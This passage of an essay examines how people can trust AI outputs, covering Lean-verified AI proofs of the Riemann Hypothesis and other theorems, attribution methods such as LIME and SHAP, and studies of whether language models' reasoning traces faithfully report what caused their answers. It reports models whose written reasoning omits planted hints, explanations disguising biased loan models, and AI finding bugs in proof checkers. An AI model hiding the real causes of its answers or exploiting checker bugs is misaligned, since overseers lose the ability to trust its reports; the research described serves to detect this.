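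Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it keeps the solver's answer. The translator doesn't have to describe how the solver reached that answer, which would be a much stronger requirement. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, from explainability, which concerns how the model reasoned.

### Relying on a record

When nobody can check an answer, people can instead ask how often the process that produced it has been right. The philosopher Juan Durán and his colleagues have developed this idea into a theory called computational reliabilism. As Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) state the theory in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, a person is justified in accepting a system's output for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task, meaning that it usually gives adequate results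 in the kinds of cases where people use it.

There are three kinds of evidence that a system is reliable. The first is its technical performance, such as its accuracy and how it handles unfamiliar cases. The second is how well it fits the knowledge of the field, for instance whether a medical program measures something that matters medically. The third is scrutiny by other people, through audits, debate and reports of failures. Ferrario and colleagues also apply the theory to people who work with an AI. If a person and an AI have done better together than either did alone, this is strong evidence of reliability, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. It isn't necessary because nobody can improve on a perfect machine, and it isn't sufficient because two poor judges may do better together and still be poor.

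Durán and Karin Jongsma have also argued that explanations can't replace such a record. As Buijsman (2023) describes their argument in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, explaining an opaque model with another program leaves people needing a reason to believe the second program, and so on without end. Buijsman replies that most explanation tools aren't opaque themselves, and that some of the information they provide is plainly correct, such as which small change to the inputs would alter the output. The regress doesn't threaten certificates, because a reader can compare the path with the maze without trusting whatever drew it.

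Alex London argues that people should choose algorithms, like drugs, by how well they perform in tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and some treatments with a convincing theory behind them turned out to harm patients. Buijsman answers that a doctor who prescribes aspirin can still give her reasons, such as the patient's symptoms and the results of trials. A diagnostic algorithm does part of the doctor's reasoning, so it is more natural to compare it with her than with the drug. He allows, however, that patients may trust doctors more for their record than for their reasons.

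Even a good record has serious limits. If a model is right about 950 of 1,000 applications, the record doesn't show which 50 it got wrong. Those mistakes may also fall mostly on one group. A model that is right about 882 of 900 employees and 68 of 100 self-employed people is 95% accurate overall but wrong about nearly a third of the self-employed. And last year's record may be a poor guide if the bank has since updated the model or many local employers have closed.

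For loans, the record is also incomplete. The bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can't count the reliable borrowers it turned down. A model could reject thousands of them and still have an excellent record on the loans the bank approved. To estimate how many reliable borrowers the model rejects, the bank would have to approve a random sample of the rejected applications and accept the losses from any borrowers who default.

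## Mathematical proofs that are checked but not understood

Nobody can prove that a borrower will default, so a bank may have to rely on its model's track record. Mathematicians can prove their claims, and until recently they checked one another's proofs by reading them. Reading a proof to check it usually also taught the reader something about why the theorem was true. Computer programs can now check proofs, and AI systems can write proofs that nobody has read, so people can be certain of a theorem without knowing why it holds.

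A proof can establish even a simple fact without explaining it. To show that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, a pupil could add them one at a time. Every step is certain, but the calculation doesn't help her find the total for the numbers up to 1,000. She could also pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101. The pairing explains the answer as well as proving it, because it relies on a pattern she can use again. For the numbers up to 1,000, it gives 500 pairs of 1,001, or 500,500.

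### Seventeen million lines and no paper

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points in the complex plane. According to the hypothesis, all of those other points lie on the line where the real part is ½. If this is true, it limits how far the number of primes up to any given size can stray from a standard estimate.

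On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with its model Claude. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions. It consists of 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). No paper came with it. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

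Every step of a Lean proof must follow by fixed rules from a few axioms or earlier results. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step, so nobody has to judge whether the argument sounds right. Someone who read one line of Alpöge's code every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to finish. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all the files compiled on the day of the release, and that a checker written independently of Lean's kernel then accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

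The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they were fully confident the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Rubinstein's own checks at the University of Waterloo also finished that day without errors.

### What a person still has to understand

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. The Lean and Mathlib communities used them as their criteria:

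| Question | What could go wrong | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem? | The code proves something else | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Lean rejects part of it | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | An altered definition makes the claim trivial | Two independent tools found an exact match with Mathlib's statement |
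| Is the proof valid? | It exploits a bug in the kernel | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

Computers do most of this work, though they may need to be large. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could not vouch for the proof until he saw it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a 96-core machine.

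But somebody still has to understand the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that if *n* is at least 3, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Buzzard gives a version that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement:

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \;\rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

The statement looks right but is false, because ℕ in Lean includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it would compile.

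A slip that makes a statement true for a trivial reason is more dangerous. Suppose the programmer had also required *c* to be smaller than *a*. Then *aⁿ* alone would be larger than *cⁿ*, and a proof of a few lines would compile. Lean would have accepted a proof labelled "Fermat's Last Theorem", and only someone who read the statement and knew what it should say would notice the problem.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of it more than a year before the proof. In Alpöge's code, two short files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 only help to prove it, as the interactive map *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows.

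Other mathematical claims are much harder to state formally. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a random mistake would probably have made the statement false and therefore unprovable.

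Mathematicians had trouble with definitions long before computers. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) gives the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. The formula holds for the solids Euler had in mind, which have no holes or hollows. But for a solid shaped like a picture frame the total is 0, and for a cube with a hollow inside it is 4. Mathematicians took another century to define exactly which solids the formula covers. A proof checker such as Lean could not have determined which definition Euler wanted.

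The question about bugs also became more pressing in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and in the independent checkers. DeMillo and Lipton mention a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that got past both the kernel and an independent checker. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug unless somebody asked it to. He still built a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided ordinary set theory is sound. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

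### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

Alpöge published only code. More often, an AI-written proof comes as both a paper for people to read and Lean code for a computer to check, and readers may assume the two contain the same argument.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. By Buzzard's count, 290 of the results came with Lean code, but for about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

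Even when the code proves the right theorem, the written argument may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level example. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a written proof that factorises the expression wrongly, as

$$(x-1)(x+1)^2$$

At *x* = 0 this equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. They asked the chatbot to turn the argument into Lean code that compiles. It found the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean confirmed the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

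Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of these equations can break down in a finite time. At one step, the paper bounds a function and its derivatives by using four further derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, because it uses a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code therefore doesn't confirm the paper's bound, and that the paper needs the same scrutiny from referees as any other. They don't say that the bound is wrong.

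They also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of written mathematics is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Somebody could still compare one paper with its Lean code line by line. But this means that a mathematician who wants to learn a technique from the paper can't assume the technique is correct just because Lean has verified the theorem.

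### Attempts to write a readable account

Within days, mathematicians began to work out why the Riemann proof works. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides the argument into 14 components and describes its overall course. The hard part is proving an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, these sums would sometimes exceed the bound, so no such zero exists. Because the zeros are symmetric about the line, there are none to the left either.

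Rubinstein posted a 164-page draft account on 21 November and a 265-page one the next day, written with the help of three AI systems. The account aims for the style of classical number theory. It reduces the upper bound to 13 hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so it doesn't prove the bound itself.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, released a rewritten Lean proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in an edition meant to be easier to read. The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original, and by the next day it had passed all of Rubinstein's checks too.

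On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, as Plus Maths reported in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. A day later, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offered a short derivation that builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein. Mathematicians could now follow the route from a crucial arithmetic bound to the theorem, but these written accounts did not yet include a full proof of the bound.

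The size of Sernau's reduction suggests that most of the original code was repetition or detour. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured something similar in 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Suppose a proof needs the same 100-line calculation in ten places. If the author proves it once as a separate result and cites it each time, the proof becomes roughly 900 lines shorter. Aryal calculated how much each proof could save in this way and how much of the saving its author had actually made:

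| Measure | OpenAI's proofs | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the available compression used | 31% | 73% |
| The same, for proofs that call no automated tools | 55% | 86% |
| Proofs that are longer with their intermediate claims than without them | 40% | 13% |

An intermediate claim is normally there to make the rest of the argument shorter or clearer. In two fifths of OpenAI's proofs, the intermediate claims together only added length. This matters to a human reader because a result that an author states once and uses ten times is often the idea most worth learning. Similarly, people who explain examples to themselves learn by finding a pattern that covers many cases. When a proof repeats the same steps ten times in slightly different forms, the reader has to find the pattern herself.

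The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI. Mathlib's contributors edit their proofs so that other people can reuse them, while OpenAI released some of its code unfinished. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing a first draft with a reference work. Compression is also an imperfect measure of how well a proof explains, since a very short proof can be harder to follow than a longer one.

### From a solution to a textbook

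Before computers could write proofs, the mathematician who solved a famous problem usually had to explain the solution to get anyone to believe it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that mathematicians could for this reason treat solving problems as a stand-in for their other goals, such as developing techniques and training students. If AI pursues solutions alone, the other goals may no longer follow. He divides the work into five stages, and the Riemann proof went through them at very different speeds:

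| Stage | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Solving the problem | Done, and public since 20 November |
| Verifying the solution | Done by 21 November |
| Explaining it clearly | Partial accounts, with gaps |
| Digestion and acceptance by other mathematicians | Broad confidence in the theorem, but the ideas are only beginning to spread |
| Absorption into textbooks | Not started |

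Tao thinks the last stage is the slowest and the most valuable, because that is when mathematicians replace the first proof of a theorem with the right one and connect the theorem to everything else they know. AI systems also depend on this stage, since they learned from the textbooks and theories it produced.

Tao doubts that better AI writing would be enough to explain a proof. The systems of mid-2026 often explained trivial steps at length and new ideas too briefly. But a proof can also be too polished. When a human author finds a step difficult, the text tends to show it, perhaps through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful argument, so readers know where to slow down. If every step reads equally smoothly, they lose that signal. As a young man, Tao covered a difficult paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he says that struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain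 thought.

In the same essay, written three months before the Riemann proof, Tao warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody could explain. He would call such a proof incomplete, and he suggests that authors not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert talk about it. On the day of Alpöge's release, in the blog post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. A proof about the Euler equations for fluids, which people could read and Lean had checked, came first. A new Navier–Stokes proof, which had a clear strategy but a rough write-up, came second, and the Riemann proof came last.

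In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had taken a similar position in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) thinks that whoever proves a theorem already has a duty to explain it, at least by saying which steps are new and which are well known. She accuses OpenAI of ignoring this duty in its October papers.

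In September a writer for the blog *Computational Complexity* (2026) observed that researchers had begun to use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing it up in a form that explains it. If the credit goes to whoever has the first verified proof, authors may have less reason to spend months on the explanation.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for 2027 to include a video of an author explaining the work. Its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Trying to explain something tends to expose gaps in a person's understanding, as Rozenblit and Keil found when they asked people to explain how zips and toilets work. But an author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote, so unexpected questions from an audience would be a harder test.

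### Whether an unread proof is a proof

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against attempts to verify computer programs by formal proof. They said that a proof gains acceptance through a social process, in which mathematicians come to believe a theorem after they have read, criticised and generalised its proof and used it in their own work. DeMillo and Lipton have now revived this argument to criticise OpenAI's October papers. They write that a machine's unreadable output "fails to function as a proof at all", because it gives people a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and no idea that they can use elsewhere. De Toffoli and Duede likewise argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it.

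DeMillo and Lipton also object that a computer check only moves the need for trust to the definitions, the kernel, the compiler and the operating system. They propose that AI companies choose one interesting theorem and send somebody to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain the proof and answer questions from the audience.

The Riemann proof fits only part of this account. Many mathematicians were confident of the theorem within about a day, before anyone could have read the argument. The 1979 view would not lead one to expect this. But that confidence still took a good deal of social work. Experts had vetted the formal statement, Buzzard had published criteria in advance, dozens of volunteers compiled the code, and programmers had written competing checkers in different languages. People scrutinized the statement and the tools, as mathematicians used to scrutinize the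 argument. All the checkers could still share a bug, but human referees miss errors too, and they can't reread 17 million lines in an afternoon.

DeMillo and Lipton are more persuasive about the uses of an unread proof. A graduate student can't learn a technique from a proof she can't follow. But they underrate several uses of being certain that a theorem is true, even without understanding why.

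Many theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". DeMillo and Lipton reply that these theorems are valid either way and that nobody goes through the literature deleting the "if". They are right about the logic, but anyone who wants to use a theorem's conclusion needs the hypothesis to hold. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be always right only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. That guarantee now holds unconditionally, and a programmer can rely on it without understanding any of the proof.

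A verified proof also gives people who want to understand a theorem a safe place to start. Sernau's group could cut most of the original code and find out within a day whether the result still proved the theorem. An ordinary long proof would need new referees after each major revision. On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician, Ravi Vakil, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Although the draft was written for people to read, its readers could not be sure that the theorem was true.

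Formal checking also lets mathematicians work with people they have never met. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that this is what they value most about it. Once a result is in Lean's library, anyone can use it without having to judge whether its author was careful.

Certainty could still hinder understanding if people lose interest in a problem once a machine has solved it. DeMillo and Lipton report Tao's warning that an undigested solution may discourage others from looking for a more illuminating one. That hasn't happened with the Riemann hypothesis, but it is the most famous problem in mathematics. It may take much longer for anyone to read the solutions to less famous problems. According to Tao, by August 2026 sites such as an online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős had already collected dozens of AI-generated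 proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to check.

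## Whether an explanation matches what the machine did

You can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. But an applicant who suspects that a bank's model marked her down for her postcode wants to know what the model did. A reason that sounds sensible doesn't answer her question if it played no part in the model's decision. Such reasons are easy to produce, and people give them for their own choices without meaning to deceive anyone.

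### Reasons people give for their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

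In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising a related pair doubled the share who gave the expected answer (here, "Tide"), from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students still remembered the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

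Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their choices by picking the most plausible cause, much as a stranger would, rather than by observing the actual cause. In one experiment, students read a harrowing scene from a novel, some with certain descriptive passages removed. Removing the passages made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. Yet students who had read the passages thought these had made the scene more moving, and students who hadn't read them predicted almost exactly the same effect. On this account, people explain their choices correctly when the true cause is also an obvious one.

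Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Their studies show that people's reports can be badly wrong, not that they always are. The article also became much more famous than the follow-up research justified. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no experimental research programme was continuing the work.

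### How to test an explanation

Nisbett and Wilson had arranged the stockings themselves, so they could tell that the shoppers were wrong. Researchers test explanations of machines in a similar way, by changing something and running the machine again. If an explanation gives the applicant's debts as the main reason for her refusal, the auditor can lower the debts in her file and see whether the model now approves her. He can also change her postcode, which should make no difference if the explanation is complete. If he has access to the model's internal workings, he can alter part of them instead. Researchers can also plant an influence and see whether the explanation mentions it.

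*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes an image classifier that won a competition partly by recognising horses from a copyright mark that many of the horse photographs happened to carry. Neither the organisers nor the other competitors noticed for years, until heatmaps revealed that the classifier was using the mark. Feature attribution can therefore reveal a real influence that nobody was looking for, but it doesn't do so dependably.

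### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that any heatmap method should pass. They replaced the numbers a classifier had learned in training with random ones. A heatmap that depends on what the classifier has learned should then look quite different. Heatmaps from plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, did change. Those from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the classifier. People may have found these heatmaps convincing because a clear outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the label "bird".

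*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the test result also depends on the pictures. When a picture contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed a modified version of the test. A survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), still lists Guided Backpropagation as failing the original test, which most other gradient-based methods pass. Passing shows only that a heatmap depends on the model, which doesn't mean it describes the model correctly.

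An owner who wants to hide how a model decides can also make its explanations misleading. LIME and SHAP, the attribution methods described earlier, test a model on artificial cases made by altering a real one. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes models built to decide purely by race or gender on real cases but give harmless answers on artificial ones. In a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, the model used only gender to decide real cases, but LIME ranked a harmless financial figure as the most important input for 91% of them. The version designed to fool SHAP succeeded for 85%, though it matched the biased decisions less exactly.

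### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

Explanation methods disagree even when nobody is cheating. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods' explanations of one prediction that a patient had diabetes. Three gave blood glucose as an important reason, while the fourth ranked a score for family history first. The patient's body mass index counted against diabetes in SHAP's explanation but in favour of it in LIME's.

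Two methods can disagree like this without either being wrong. Suppose a bank refuses people only if they have both high debts and a new job. Changing either fact would reverse the decision, so one method might give each fact full credit and another might split the credit between them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly points out that methods that share out a fixed total can do so in several defensible ways. But an applicant who receives one set of scores can't tell that another method would have given her a different set.

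Rawal and colleagues also offer a defence against disguised bias, a test called AXE that uses only real cases. To evaluate an explanation that ranks income first, AXE tries to predict the model's decision about an applicant from its decisions about others with similar incomes. If gender determines the decision, income will predict it badly and gender will predict it well. AXE detected the disguised bias in every case they tried. However, it measures how well an input predicts the decision, and an input can predict a decision without causing it. If the model uses debt, and people in one postcode tend to have higher debts, postcode may do well on this test even though the model never uses it.

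How often attributions fail also depends on the data. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME each failed a test of faithfulness 6% of the time on Californian house prices. On wine quality, SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. The wine data consist of 11 chemical measurements that tend to vary together, which makes it harder to tell which ones mattered.

Even a correct explanation of one decision may reveal nothing about a complicated model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models the bank might be using, then rule out those that would have approved the refused applicant. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the remaining models to a less complex collection, as measured by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a collection of models can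 fit random noise. They prove that counterfactual and gradient explanations aren't informative if the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP scores aren't if it could be a decision tree of any size.

Suppose the bank truthfully tells the applicant that it would have approved her if her repayments had been 40% of her income. If the model could be arbitrarily irregular, it might still refuse her at 39%. She learns much more if the bank can also guarantee that small changes in her file have only small effects, or that the same explanation holds for everyone with a similar file. Günther and colleagues think current explanations of single decisions can hardly satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act without such guarantees. This may be a little too strict from the applicant's point of view, because this one fact is useful to her if she can reach exactly 40% and the bank keeps its word. But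 an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats people in general needs a guarantee, and someone has to test whether it holds.

### The case for models people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks banks and courts should avoid this problem by using models simple enough to need no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she says that separate explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the model completely could replace it. Like the simpler stand-in that Vredenburgh suggests, a separate explanation fails wherever it disagrees with the model.

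An explanation may closely match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts from age and criminal record whether a prisoner will be arrested again after release. Both facts are correlated with race in the data she has seen, so a rule based on race might reproduce the model's predictions fairly well. But the explanation "The model predicts that you will be arrested because you are black" would be false, because the model does not use race.

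Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well. The simpler model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. Rudin thinks companies keep selling complicated models partly because nobody would pay much for three rules. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that she proposes forbidding black boxes for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, unless the user can prove that no readable model is about as accurate.

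Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an approximate explanation can still be useful. They cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in finding lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher with heatmaps than with a black box alone. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model would respond to changed inputs. They also repeat the point from Zerilli's group that human experts are often no more transparent.

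These replies show that rough explanations can improve decisions, but they don't help someone who needs to know whether a model discriminates. The comparison with human experts isn't very reassuring either, given how the shoppers explained their choice of stockings. But Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. A statement such as "You would have been approved at 40%" can be exactly true without describing most of the model.

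Rudin's proposal to use readable models seems reasonable for loans, which banks decide mostly from tables of figures. A readable model may still be unfair, but people can see the rule they are objecting to. The proposal doesn't work for every task, since nobody can write a chatbot as a short list of rules.

### Planting a hint

A language model can explain itself in words, and many now write out a reasoning trace before they answer. To test whether the trace is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice. The second time, they add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

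*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how this design developed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that suggested answers and similar cues swayed language models, but the models' written reasoning never mentioned these cues. In 2025, a group at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of a complete account.

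Young then tested 12 newer or comparable models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. By one measure, they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models weren't clearly more faithful.

These percentages depend heavily on how the traces are judged. Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether each trace relied on the hint. He also tried a procedure that accepted any trace containing certain phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

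| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

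Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 often judged that the reasoning didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. The wording of the hint also matters. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier result, and he attributes this partly to his more explicit hints. The two studies therefore don't show that models became more honest between 2025 and 2026. Some switches may also have happened by chance, since Young asked each question only once without a hint.

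Final answers, which are all that many users read, mentioned the hint much less often than the traces did. In a rough keyword count, about 87% of traces mentioned it, compared with 29% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Final answers are usually short, which may explain some of the gap.

Asking a model to explain its answer doesn't reliably reveal what caused it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasoning into models' traces, which reliably changed their answers. When asked to explain those answers, the models seldom mentioned the inserted reasoning and, like the shoppers, gave some other reason. Qwen3-235B mentioned it only 17.9% of the time when it was extreme, and more often when it was plausible.

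### Whether an explanation helps predict the model

Newer models follow planted hints less often, so researchers have fewer cases to judge. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. The observers, five other language models, might be told that a model had diagnosed heart disease in one patient and asked to predict its diagnosis for another who differed only in age. Each observer made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. As in the nutrition experiments, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the observers achieved.

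The scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The explanations contained real information about how the models decide, but left most of the observers' mistakes uncorrected.

An explanation from a different model that had given the same answer was almost as helpful. For the best GPT-5 models, the score was 0.36 with their own explanations and 0.32 with another model's, and the other families showed smaller differences. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the difference is small, and most of the benefit apparently came from reasons that any capable model would have judged plausible. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that people explain their own behavior largely with reasons that would seem plausible to anyone.

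Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although its explanation implied that it would drive on again.

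### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

A trace that doesn't mention the professor may still be accurate in what it does say. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the planted-hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A model performs huge numbers of operations in parallel, and any readable account has to leave out nearly all of them.

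Zaman and Srivastava ran other tests on traces that had failed the hint test. One test replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the model must have been using what it wrote. Another altered the model so that it "unlearned" a single step of its reasoning, and checked whether its answer changed. In some models, more than half the traces that had failed the hint test passed one of these other tests. Zaman and Srivastava also let models answer repeatedly. With 16 attempts, one small model had about a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. Repetition hardly helped when the hint was a visual mark or came in the question's data.

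The distinction is sound, but it doesn't make the explanation adequate for every reader. Someone who sees only one trace gains nothing from a mention in a different attempt. And if the applicant's complaint is about her postcode, an accurate account of her debts that omits the postcode misleads her about the one thing she wanted to know.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's internal calculations instead of relying on what it writes. One tool, the logit lens, translates the numbers at an intermediate stage into the words they most nearly correspond to. Zaman and Srivastava used it to follow ideas related to a hint through a model's calculation, even when the written reasoning never mentioned the hint.

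Finding an idea inside a model doesn't prove that the idea affected the answer. To measure such effects, Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis, which separates the influence a hint has through the written reasoning from the influence that bypasses it. In principle, one can give the model the question without the hint, together with the reasoning it wrote when the hint was present. If the model still chooses the hinted answer, the reasoning has carried the hint's influence. They found that the reasoning can do this without mentioning the hint, so an experiment can detect an influence that someone reading the reasoning would miss.

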